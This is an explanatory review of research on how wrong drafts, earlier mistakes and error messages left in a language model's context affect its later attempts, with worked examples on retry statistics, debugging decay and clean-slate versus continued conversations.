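The published margins of error look too small for 160 attempts at ten problems; the margin for GPT-OSS-20B's clean-slate score, for example, is about 1.5 points. But a 34-point drop is larger than any plausible margin of error, and the same pattern appears on tasks with hundreds of problems.

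Wrong drafts lowered the proprietary models' scores much less, but this is weak evidence that those models are immune. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that were hard for the anchor models, but Gemini 3 Pro solved the AIME 2024 ones in 158 of 160 clean-slate attempts. The drafts also came from weaker models, so Gemini was never tested on its own mistakes. GPT-5's score had more room to fall on HMMT 2024, where it was 76.6% from a clean slate and 77.7% with a wrong draft, but a wrong draft lowered it by about six points in each of the 2025 contests. The Gemini figures may also contain a copying error, since half of the twelve published for Gemini 2.5 Pro are identical to those for Gemini 3 Pro.

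### Which controls they ran

How much a failed draft harms the next attempt depends partly on the prompt. When Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to check the draft first, GPT-OSS-20B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 41.3%, recovering about two-thirds of its 34-point fall. Most of the other models were less sensitive to the instruction. Qwen3-32B rose only from 41.3% to 43.8%, and Nemotron-32B slipped from 67.5% to 66.9%. Drag still occurs without the instruction, but GPT-OSS-20B is a poor guide to its usual size.

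The researchers also moved the problem to the start of the prompt and the draft to the middle, where models tend to use text less. This raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on HMMT 2025 from 48.5% to 53.6%, still below its clean-slate 61.0%, but lowered its score on the Python questions from 81.0% to 55.5%. They also tested contexts with up to four drafts, some correct and some not. Accuracy fell further as wrong drafts accumulated and generally rose when the drafts were correct, which agrees with the human evidence that good examples help.

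They did not run the control with irrelevant text. The correct drafts partly make up for this, since they also add text and scores went up. But a correct draft contains the answer, and that benefit could easily hide any harm from the extra length. The measure of likeness is better evidence that content matters.

### Tree edit distance by hand

In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to make 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and suppose the failed draft is (1 + 2) × (3 + 4), which makes 21. It has this tree:

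```
        ×
      /   \
     +     +
    / \   / \
   1   2 3   4
```

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one tree into another, where a change relabels a node, deletes one or inserts one. Here are three possible second attempts:

- (1 + 2) × (3 × 4) makes 36. One change, from the second plus sign to a multiplication sign, gets there from the draft, so the distance is 1.
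- (1 + 3) × (2 + 4) makes 24. Relabelling the 2 as 3 and the 3 as 2 is enough, so the distance is 2.
- ((1 × 2) × 3) × 4 also makes 24. To get there, delete the right-hand plus sign, insert a multiplication sign that joins the left-hand pair to the 3, and relabel the remaining plus sign as multiplication. The distance is 3.

The second attempt keeps the draft's plan of multiplying two sums and is correct, so a short distance from the draft does not imply a bad answer.

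Cheng and colleagues measured how far each wrong draft was from the model's clean-slate answers and from its error-conditioned answers. The error-conditioned answers were closer to the draft across the models. The gap remained when the context contained two drafts and they measured the distance to the nearer one, and also when they deleted the sentence that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas.

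This comparison answers the objection that a solver would have thought of the same ideas anyway, because the clean-slate answers show what the model produces without seeing a draft. Another objection is that wrong answers may resemble one another, and the error-conditioned set contains more of them. To address this, Cheng and colleagues looked separately at attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those attempts, several models solved about as many puzzles as they did from a clean slate, but their answers were generally still closer to the draft than the clean-slate answers were. The first prediction, that a solver copies what is wrong, therefore has good support in the Game of 24. Contest solutions can't be parsed into trees as neatly, so the only evidence for those tasks is the loss of accuracy.

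### Errors on earlier steps

A related problem is that in a long task, a mistake at one step may make later mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. In the main experiments, the model received one word per turn and had to reply with the running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the first two totals are 88 and 57. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so one mistake does not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

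Qwen3-32B's accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. It was almost perfect on the first step, yet fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes by turn 15. If a model instead got each step right with the same probability p, it would get through H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Its chance of a perfect run would fall to one half at H = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999, so small gains in reliability would let it complete much longer tasks.

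To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. A history with no errors shows the effect of length alone. It is a cleaner control than a correct draft because the earlier totals do not include the total the model has to give next.

With an error-free history, larger models did better at turn 100, and some with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a history full of errors with more errors.

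When Qwen3 models had thinking switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect.

Serval's ledger clearly shows an error persisting. At around step 100, Serval replaced the count in the model's own line with a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Irrelevant text could not have produced an offset of exactly 10. However, the task requires the model to continue from its last count, so the model was arguably following instructions. Serval also did not test the thinking mode.

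Outside such simple tasks, the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. But an agent may repeat itself only because it is bad at that step, and the study had no clean-slate runs for comparison.

### Why thinking helped in one test and not the other

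Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, and both lost a lot of accuracy. So the same family of models showed contextual drag but not self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the lack of self-conditioning. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation, and the harness removes the thinking from earlier turns, which may weaken their influence. Neither reason explains the difference by itself, because Cheng and colleagues also used reasoning models and removed the thinking from their drafts.

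The more likely explanation is what remains in the context and what the prompt asks for. The running-sum history contains only numbers, while a failed draft contains a written solution to the same problem. A thinking model can work out the new total without using its old answers, and Sinha and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models did not refer back to them. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, told their models to go through the draft line by line. A running sum also has one obvious method, which leaves little to fixate on, whereas a contest problem requires the solver to choose an approach, and the draft supplies one.

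If this is right, a thinking model that has to inspect its old totals should lose some of its advantage. Sinha and colleagues came close to testing this when they told Qwen3 thinking models to recheck the previous total at each turn. Performance hardly improved, and the models often made mistakes in the recheck itself. The opposite test would help settle the question. It would give a model a contest problem with a draft in its context and an instruction to ignore the draft.

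### Recovering from an error in the same attempt

A reasoning model may try, reject and retry several ideas before it answers, so its reasoning can contain a self-correction loop. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) stopped each model after 100 tokens of a solution. A second model then inserted a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point or division instead of multiplication, and the first model continued as though it had written the mistake.

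Inserted mistakes reduced the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on school mathematics problems only from 96.4% to 89.3%. Llama 3.3 70B, which was as accurate as R1 without them, fell to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. So models without special training for long reasoning sometimes recover from errors, but R1 did so far more reliably.

Silver and colleagues repeated the experiment with openings written by another model. For six of the seven models, this changed the school mathematics score by less than five points. These six fit the third prediction, that a model should have no special trouble with its own errors unless the wording or a label marked them out. The exception was QwQ 32B, an early reasoning model, which scored 66.4% after its own opening and only 24.0% after the other model's. Silver and colleagues suspect that it uses its self-checking style only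 when the preceding text is in that style. If so, it would be safer for a model to continue its own draft than another model's.

The inserted mistakes were also fairly easy to spot, because many contradicted the problem statement or simple arithmetic. Errors that arise naturally seem harder to recover from. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from 40.8% of the failures detected in their reasoning on competition mathematics problems, compared with 17.8% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often than the thinking models. The written reasoning can also be misleading. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reach a correct final answer even when an inserted error has corrupted the reasoning that leads to it.

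Carrying on can also do harm. *FoE* (2026) argues that the first solution in a long piece of reasoning tends to be the best, and that material from it can contaminate later reasoning, so that the model ends up overturning a correct answer.

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a clean-slate test within a single attempt. The researchers gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for words or phrases. When a model explicitly noticed a conflict, it failed to revise effectively afterwards in 33% to 67% of attempts, depending on the model. The researchers then resumed attempts that had reached such a conflict, with and without the earlier reasoning.

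Models kept a wrong candidate significantly less often without the earlier reasoning, which suggests that seeing it had made them repeat the error. But they corrected their answers only slightly more often, and often made a different error instead. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have missed most of the fixation, while the benefit of removing it would have been exaggerated if the test had measured only how closely new answers resembled old ones.

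### When reasoning goes round in circles

Some reasoning models repeat the same passage until they reach their output limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. On AIME problems at low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Models usually looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on a larger model's output, looped in 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest.

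In one example, the model had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake with the rule for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started the analysis again. The repetition resembles fixation, though the mechanisms Pipis and colleagues describe do not require the model to copy its earlier failure. A model with a slight bias towards one option will tend to choose it again whenever a similar decision comes up, and a low temperature turns that slight preference into a fixed choice.

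A model can also repeat itself when the correct next step is hard to learn. Suppose that at some point the training text makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%, but the model has not learned which of five possible next steps is correct. It spreads the 70% evenly over all five, giving each a probability of 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most likely single choice, so at temperature 0 the model restates it every time.

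Once repetition has begun, the context does contribute, because each repeat raises the probability the model assigns to the next. Even then, it does not make every model loop. Pipis and colleagues cut off a different answer just before its final loop and had the larger model QwQ-32B continue it, also at temperature 0. QwQ-32B did not loop and made progress on the problem. To learn whether the failed analysis caused the repeated mistake about divisibility, one would have to delete that analysis and measure how often the mistake came back.

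Raising the temperature removes most loops, but the small models still write much longer answers than the larger ones, so Pipis and colleagues consider a higher temperature a stopgap.

### The water jars again

In Luchins's jar problems, a method that had worked kept people from finding a better one, an effect psychologists call a mental set. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o for the same effect, using sums with a missing number. Solving 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? requires adding up the left side and subtracting 3. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the sevens cancel, so adding 5 and 9 is enough. If models form a mental set, seeing sums of the first kind beforehand should make them worse at the second kind or keep them using the longer method.

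The examples mostly helped. When the models reasoned step by step, both Llama models solved four of the six shortcut problems after seeing the longer problems, up from three, and GPT-4o stayed at four. The number of steps did not change. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o improved from two to four, while the smaller Llama fell from one to zero.

With six problems of each type, a difference of one problem means very little. Counting steps is also a crude way to detect a shortcut, since prompting a model to reason step by step adds steps anyway. These examples were not failed drafts, so the result does not contradict contextual drag. It does count against applying the human finding directly to models, because people who had practised the long method were usually worse at seeing the short one.

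A more recent experiment is closer to Luchins's. *When Context Sticks* (2026) showed models a series of examples that followed a linear rule and then switched to a quadratic one. The models made larger errors after the switch when they had seen more linear examples. Quadratic examples helped them recover, but less so after a long run of linear ones. Crooks and McNeil found the same pattern in people practising with the jars. However, fitting curves is very different from solving problems in words, and the strength of the effect depended on how the researchers trained the models.

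### What tests of newer models add

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a failed attempt does not always harm the next one. It tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 40 tasks in which they controlled a simulated robot arm. Each task hid a trap that defeated the obvious strategy. In one, a key would not turn clockwise, so the robot had to turn it the other way. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50.0% of cases and within three attempts in 86.7%. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 were 47.5% and 82.5%.

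Second and third tries can succeed by luck, so Xie and colleagues also gave the same scene to fresh agents with no memory of the failure. They did this for the 34 tasks in which the scene could be reset. Agents that retried with the history consistently did better than the fresh agents.

The failed attempts in this experiment contained facts that the agents could not have learned from the instructions, such as that the key jams. Xie and colleagues also chose tasks that an agent could not solve by repeating its first strategy, which gives memory the best possible chance to help. By contrast, a wrong draft solution to a contest problem adds no information about the problem and only shows a wrong approach. An ordinary coding failure falls between these two cases, since the failed test reveals a fact about the program but the faulty code still offers a method to imitate.

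An agent that has the information may not use it to change its plan. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents that had failed a puzzle about unscrewing bolts wrote an account of what went wrong before they tried again. In all 24 accounts, the agents blamed the execution or what they had been able to see. They recommended resuming or retesting the old plan in 15 of the accounts and never proposed a different one. This looks like fixation on a plan, though a fresh agent might have chosen the same plan.

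Neither experiment shows a model its own wrong draft on a hard problem that is fully stated from the start. Cheng and colleagues tested models as new as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but on problems chosen to be difficult for weaker models. There appears to be no published equivalent for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Such a test would need problems that these models fail about half the time, with drafts taken from those failures.

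## Working out what repeated attempts are worth

Most people who run a self-correction loop have no clean-slate attempts to compare it with. They have only success rates, such as the share of tasks solved on the first try and the share solved within three. Harder tasks are more likely to reach a later try, so the success rate can fall from one try to the next even if failed attempts don't damage the ones that follow. Even a formula that fits the data exactly doesn't establish whether such damage occurs.

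### Independent tries and contaminated ones

Suppose every task has the same chance p of success on each try, and no try affects another. All K tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.5 and three tries, that is 87.5%.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, changes one assumption. The first try succeeds with probability p0, and every later try with a lower probability p1, because the failed attempts are still in the context. The chance of success within K tries is the chance of succeeding at once, plus the chance of failing at first and recovering later:

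p0 + (1 − p0)[1 − (1 − p1)^(K−1)]

If p1 equals p0, this reduces to the formula for independent tries.

Yang applies the formula to a commercial coding agent called Verdent. According to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the agent resolved 76.1% of issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues that experienced developers have checked. If the tries were independent, the agent should have resolved 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6% within three. With p1 = 0.113, Yang's formula gives a much lower figure:

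- The first try fails with probability 1 − 0.761 = 0.239.
- The two later tries both fail with probability 0.887² = 0.787, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.213.
- The total is 0.761 + 0.239 × 0.213 = 0.812.

On this account, a failed attempt in the context cuts the chance of success from 76.1% to 11.3%. Yang adds that clearing the context before each retry would raise the share of tasks resolved within three tries from 81.2% to 98.6%, a relative increase of 21%. Assuming eight steps per task, Yang also calculates that contamination multiplies the error rate per step by 7.1. The multiplier would be 3.7 if each task had only one step.

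### The same figures without contamination

The close match with Verdent's result is not evidence for the model, because Yang used the formula to calculate p1 from that same result. For any result between 76.1% and 98.6%, Yang could have found a value of p1 that fit just as well.

Yang also assumes the failed attempts stayed in the agent's context. Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't say what the agent could see on the second and third. Verdent compares the procedure to developers' "iterative trials and rollbacks", and a rollback could well remove the earlier attempt.

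Differences in difficulty between issues can produce the same figures. Suppose the agent always solves 73% of the issues and solves each of the other 27% with probability 0.113 per try, however often it has failed before. On the first try it solves 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.113 = 76.1%. After three tries, 0.27 × 0.887³ = 18.8% of the issues remain unsolved, so it has solved 81.2%. Later tries succeed less often because the easy issues are already solved, not because earlier attempts harmed them.

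Counting more tries wouldn't help distinguish the two accounts. Under contamination, the share of tasks still unsolved after K tries is (1 − p0)(1 − p1)^(K−1). If instead a share h of the tasks is hard and each try solves a hard task with probability q, the unsolved share is h(1 − q)^K. The two expressions are equal for every K when q = p1 and h = (1 − p0)/(1 − p1).

If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, its average success rate is 50%. Applying the formula for independent attempts to that average gives a success rate of 87.5% within three attempts, but the agent's actual rate stays at 50%. Real tasks don't divide so cleanly, but any spread in difficulty makes the formula overestimate the benefit of repeated attempts in a similar way.

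Yang's own data include two coding agents that retried from a fresh start, so no failed attempt could have contaminated the next one.

| Agent | First try | Within five tries | Prediction for independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

These agents fell 37 and 35 points short of the prediction, compared with 17 points for Verdent. Yang attributes their shortfall to differences in task difficulty and calls this a separate problem, but the same differences could explain Verdent's shortfall. Fitting the contamination formula to USEagent gives a p1 of about 0.07, which would wrongly suggest severe contamination, since USEagent had none.

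The clean-slate attempts by Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern on a smaller scale. GPT-OSS-20B solved 51.9% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt. If the problems were all equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would solve 97.4% within five attempts, but it actually solved 83.1%.

Verdent's retries may still have been contaminated, since wrong drafts lower accuracy in direct tests. Both effects may have played a part, but we can't tell from two success rates how much each contributed.

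### Success on each try

The number of successes on each try is more informative than the total. Hudes (2026), in *Escalate on Failure*, tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, on 225 programming exercises in six languages. With reasoning switched off, the model had up to ten tries at each exercise and saw the output of the failed tests after each one. It solved 90 exercises on the first try, then 83, 23, 2, 4, 2, 0, 1, 0 and 0 on the next nine tries.

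The second try solved 83 of the 135 exercises still open, or 61%, compared with 40% on the first try, even though the failed attempt was in the conversation. Yang's model rules this out because it assumes that every retry is worse than a first try. The second try probably did better because it was the first made with any test output, which helped more than the failed code hurt.

After that, the success rate fell quickly. The table shows the share of remaining exercises solved on each try in this run and in two others that used the same settings for the first four tries. The last column shows what the share would be if no try harmed another, and if the model had a constant 70% chance per try of solving 115 of the 135 exercises left after the first try and no chance of solving the other 20.

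| Try | Ten fast tries | Second run | Third run | Calculation without contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | 44% | 38% | 48% | 44% |
| 4 | 7% | 20% | 24% | 24% |

The 115 and the 70% are fitted values, so the match is no better evidence for difficulty than Yang's match is for contamination. But it shows that a steep fall can occur even when the model's chance of success on each exercise never changes.

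Hudes also switched the same model to reasoning mode after four fast tries, keeping the conversation. Within four more tries, it solved 15 of 24, 16 of 26 and 16 of 24 remaining exercises in three runs. In the run with ten fast tries, the last six solved only 7 of the 27 exercises still open after the first four. Many of the remaining exercises were therefore too hard for the fast mode, but the model could still solve them by reasoning, even with the failed attempts in the conversation.

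In two further runs, Hudes replaced the conversation at the switch with a short note that the model's earlier quick attempts had failed. With reasoning, the model then solved 21 of 24 remaining exercises in one run and 17 of 23 in the other. This comparison suggests some contamination, since the exercises left at the switch should have been about equally hard. The advantage was smaller and less consistent when the switch came after only two quick attempts. The model then solved 59 of 62 and 52 of 58 with a fresh conversation, compared with 51 of 56 and 56 of 65 when the conversation was kept. Because identical runs differed by several exercises, Hudes concludes that a fresh conversation probably gives a modest benefit.

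### How quickly debugging stops paying

Other coding experiments show much the same decline. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran four existing repair tools and a simple chat baseline for up to ten repair steps with three inexpensive models. Most of the gains came in the first three or four steps, and almost none came after five to seven.

How much the first repair helps depends on how much new information it gives the model. In one tool, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6% when the initial prompt contained the tests that the program had to pass, and by 871% when it didn't. The larger gain came from the first failure revealing requirements the model had been guessing at, not from better debugging.

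The kind of error also changes from round to round. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four attempts to repair their programs for HumanEval's 164 problems. The models repaired about 77% of programs that had failed because of an undefined name, but about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. The error message includes the undefined name, but fixing a wrong answer may require a new method. As the easy repairs succeed, wrong answers make up more of the remaining failures. Llama 3.1 8B solved 110 problems on its first attempt and 10, 4, 1 and 1 more in the four repair rounds.

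Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the decline with an exponential curve, E(t) = E0·e^(−λt). E0 is the success rate of the first attempt, t is the number of debugging rounds, and λ is the decay rate, so effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ rounds. They fitted the curve to HumanEval results from 18 models and found that most lost 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a λ of 1.33, which gives a half-life of about half a round, while Codestral 22B had a λ of 0.34, which gives about two rounds. They could not fit a curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it solved everything within about two attempts.

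The curve describes the decline but doesn't explain it, since a similar shape could appear if easy problems were solved early and left the pool. Adnan and Kuhn's second experiment is more useful. They gave nine models six attempts per problem, either in one continuous conversation or with the conversation cleared at a point chosen from the decay curve. Llama 3.1 8B solved 72.6% of the problems in one conversation and 82.3% with a fresh start, a difference of 16 problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rose from 84.1% to 92.1%. They tested two restart points for each model, and 16 of the 18 results were better than the continuous conversation.

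Problem difficulty can't explain these gains, because both procedures used the same problems and the same number of attempts. Starting over seems to have helped these models more than continuing the old conversation. But several of the gains amount to only one or two more problems solved, and the models that gained most were small and are now old.

### Refining one answer or voting over many

Cheng and colleagues also compared refinement with majority voting, using GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models that wrong drafts harmed most. For refinement, the model answered once and then received its latest answer, right or wrong, as a draft for the next attempt. Accuracy, averaged over 16 such sequences, gradually declined. Majority-vote accuracy rose steadily as the number of independent answers grew.

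Refinement lowers accuracy when it turns more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Suppose a model has answered 52 of 100 problems correctly and corrects a wrong draft 17.5% of the time, as GPT-OSS-20B did on AIME 2024. The next round corrects about 8 of the 48 wrong answers. If it also spoils more than 8 of the 52 right ones, accuracy falls. Contextual drag keeps the number of corrections low, so spoiling even a small share of the right answers can lower accuracy.

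Voting removes scattered errors but reinforces shared ones. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is correct at least 68% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the majority is correct only 32% of the time. Repeated attempts share errors more often than independent attempts would. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. This makes it harder to use for code, because two correct programs may have no line in common.

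When tests are available, a harness can try several independent programs and keep one that passes. Arimbur compared this method with repair, allowing each five tries.

| Model | Five tries with repair | Five independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The three larger models did at least as well with repair as with independent tries, unlike in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The main difference is probably that Arimbur's models received a real error message after each failure, while GPT-OSS-20B had only its own draft to work from. The smallest model did better with independent tries, and it also gained the most from a fresh start in Adnan and Kuhn's experiment.

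The comparison is confounded, however, because repair ran at temperature 0 and the independent attempts at 0.8. Arimbur also reports that repair used fewer tokens, less than half as many for the 70B model. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the independent method always generated five programs. The independent method could also stop early if each program were tested as it was generated.

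### Data that would separate the explanations

Giving each failed issue a fresh retry as well, as in the study of Python repair agents, would do much to show whether contamination or difficulty caused the later failures in the Verdent case. About 120 of the 500 issues remained after the first attempt, and retries with the failure in view solved about 14 of them. Fresh retries should also solve about 14 if difficulty alone caused the later failures. If contamination alone caused them, fresh retries should succeed as often as first attempts and solve about 91.

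The result might well fall in between. If fresh retries solved 30 of the 120 and retries with the failed attempt in context solved 14, the fall from 76% to 25% would reflect the harder tasks that remained, and the fall from 25% to 11% would reflect the failed attempt in context. Both kinds of retry would have to use the same model, settings and issues, with a temperature above 0. Since a failed attempt often comes with useful test results, a third kind of retry should include those results without the failed code. Otherwise the benefit of the test results could hide the harm from the failed code.

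Someone who can't clear the context could instead run the whole sequence of tries many times on each task. Suppose 100 runs on one task produce 50 successes on the first try. If test results don't help and the tries don't affect each other, about 25 of the remaining 50 runs should succeed on the second. If only 10 do, the task's difficulty can't explain the shortfall, because every run uses the same task.

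Illouz (2026), in *Resample the Answer*, ran a well-controlled comparison on tiny puzzle-solving networks, which are not language models. Each network repeatedly updates two sets of numbers, one holding its current answer and the other serving as working memory. Illouz gave each network up to 16 retries on every puzzle it had failed, changing one thing at a time.

| What the retry started from | Failed Sudoku puzzles recovered | Failed mixed puzzles recovered |
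|---|---|---|
| The failed state, unchanged | 74% | 16% |
| The failed state with new random working memory | 74% | 19% |
| The failed state with a new random answer | 89% | 34% |
| The initial state with a new random answer | 88% | 40% |

Most of the failed Sudoku puzzles needed only more time, which the number of failures alone would not have shown. For many of the others, the old answer was preventing a solution, and replacing it worked about as well as starting over.

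Hudes's runs with kept and fresh conversations come closest to this design among the coding experiments. But only about 25 exercises were left after four fast tries, so each exercise changes the success rate by about four percentage points.

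## Telling the model that its attempt was wrong

Warnings had mixed results with people, so the prediction was that an error signal would undo only part of the harm done by a wrong draft. The signal ranges from a bare label on the draft to the detailed output of a failed test, and the results differ a good deal between the two.

### Labelling the draft as incorrect

Cheng and colleagues reran their test of contextual drag on six open-weight models with a changed prompt. They repeatedly marked the draft as incorrect, filled in the verdict that the model previously had to reach itself, and told the model not to copy the draft's final answer, though it could still reuse sound ideas from the draft.

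The table gives success rates from a clean slate, then with an unlabelled wrong draft, then with a labelled one.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% → 55.3% → 34.1% | 58.2% → 35.7% → 44.1% | 67.6% → 42.3% → 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% → 18.8% → 17.7% | 47.0% → 16.9% → 32.1% | 58.9% → 22.7% → 50.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% → 61.5% → 71.4% | 66.8% → 49.4% → 64.9% | 67.2% → 32.7% → 80.3% |
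| Nemotron-7B | 67.8% → 52.4% → 56.2% | 51.6% → 35.3% → 50.3% | 56.5% → 23.6% → 64.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% → 31.3% → 46.9% | 57.6% → 34.2% → 54.9% | 70.6% → 40.5% → 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% → 20.2% → 30.8% | 47.8% → 27.1% → 38.2% | 61.7% → 27.8% → 66.1% |

In 48 comparisons, covering six models on eight tasks, labeling the attempt as wrong raised the model's score 39 times, but the model still fell short of its clean-slate score 42 times. The human studies predict a similar partial improvement.

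Unusually, the label lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score in all four mathematics contests. GPT-OSS-20B gained nothing from it in three of the four. One reason may be that the labelled prompt still told the model to go through the draft step by step. Removing that instruction, without adding a label, had recovered most of GPT-OSS-20B's loss on AIME 2024. For GPT-OSS-20B, the instruction seems to have done more damage than the lack of a label.

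On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues note that these questions test knowledge more than reasoning. The questions are also multiple-choice, so a model told that one option is wrong has fewer left to choose from. A model with no draft lacks that information, so the comparison favours the model with the labelled draft. A fairer baseline would rule out the same option without showing the draft.

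The copying also persisted in the Game of 24, where answers written after a draft labelled as wrong were still closer to that draft than answers written without one. The instruction not to copy covered only the final answer, so a model can obey it and still follow the same faulty method to a different wrong answer, like the students who only left the banned parts out of their bicycles.

### When the model finds the error itself

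Cheng and colleagues also went back to the attempts with an unlabelled draft and kept only those in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

In this subset, the Nemotron models recovered. Nemotron-7B solved 83.1% of AIME 2025, compared with 67.8% from a clean slate, and Nemotron-32B solved 93.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 83.8%. However, Nemotron-32B fell a few points short of its clean-slate results on the Python questions, MMLU-Redux and the Game of 24. GPT-OSS-20B did not recover on the harder tasks, solving 28.5% of AIME 2024, compared with 51.9% from a clean slate, and 25.0% of the GPQA questions, compared with 44.8%.

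The comparison uses a selected subset, and the selection favours recovery, partly because models tend to spot errors on easier questions. Nemotron-32B rejected the wrong draft at least once on only 293 of the 569 MMLU-Redux questions, and its clean-slate score on those was 77.1%, ten points above its score on the full set. Cheng and colleagues accounted for this by recalculating the clean-slate score on only those questions, but they could not account for selection among attempts at the same question.

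Suppose a model attempts one problem 16 times with a wrong draft in view. In eight attempts, it works out the right answer while checking the draft, and so rejects the draft. In two, it rejects the draft for a bad reason and then reaches a different wrong answer. In the other six, it accepts the draft. The model solves the problem in 8 of 16 attempts (50%), but if we keep only the attempts where it rejects the draft, it solves 8 of 10 (80%). If its success rate without a draft is 60%, the draft lowered that rate, yet the filtered figure makes the draft look helpful.

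The filter may therefore explain part of Nemotron's recovery. GPT-OSS-20B's failure is stronger evidence, because the filter should have made that model look better too. The labelled experiment avoids this selection because it supplied the correct verdict in every attempt. Both Nemotron models stayed below their clean-slate scores on seven of the eight tasks in that experiment.

### Separating the text from the verdict

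A failed attempt and the statement that it failed normally enter the context together, so accuracy alone can't show what each contributes. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) separates the two in six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

The setting was a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as looking up a contact or writing a file. Gumaan took a correct tool call and broke it by a fixed rule, for example by dropping a required argument or making the tool's name plural. Gumaan then gave the models the conversation and calculated how probable the broken call was as their next output, before and after the conversation recorded that the call had failed. This did not require the models to generate anything.

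Let C be the conversation before the attempt, a the broken call and e the error message. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, e)

A positive G means that the record of the failure made the model less likely to repeat the call, as intended. G was negative for all six models. It averaged −17.4 in natural logarithms, or about −1.03 per token of the call. Each token therefore became about 2.8 times (e^1.03) as probable on average, and at that rate a ten-token call would become roughly 30,000 times as probable.

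The multiplier is so large partly because the broken call was very unlikely before the failure. Gumaan therefore also compared four candidates for the next step: the broken call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the broken call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. The share after the failure was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B. At temperature 0, the models would have produced the exact broken call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

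To split the effect, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, n, which read "Call recorded." The effect of having the text in the context is then

log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)

and the further effect of marking the call as failed is

log P(a | C, a, e) − log P(a | C, a, n)

These add up to −G. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest of the six, the text contributed 11.67 and the failure mark 2.24, for a total of 13.91. Across the models, the text accounted for 83% of the effect.

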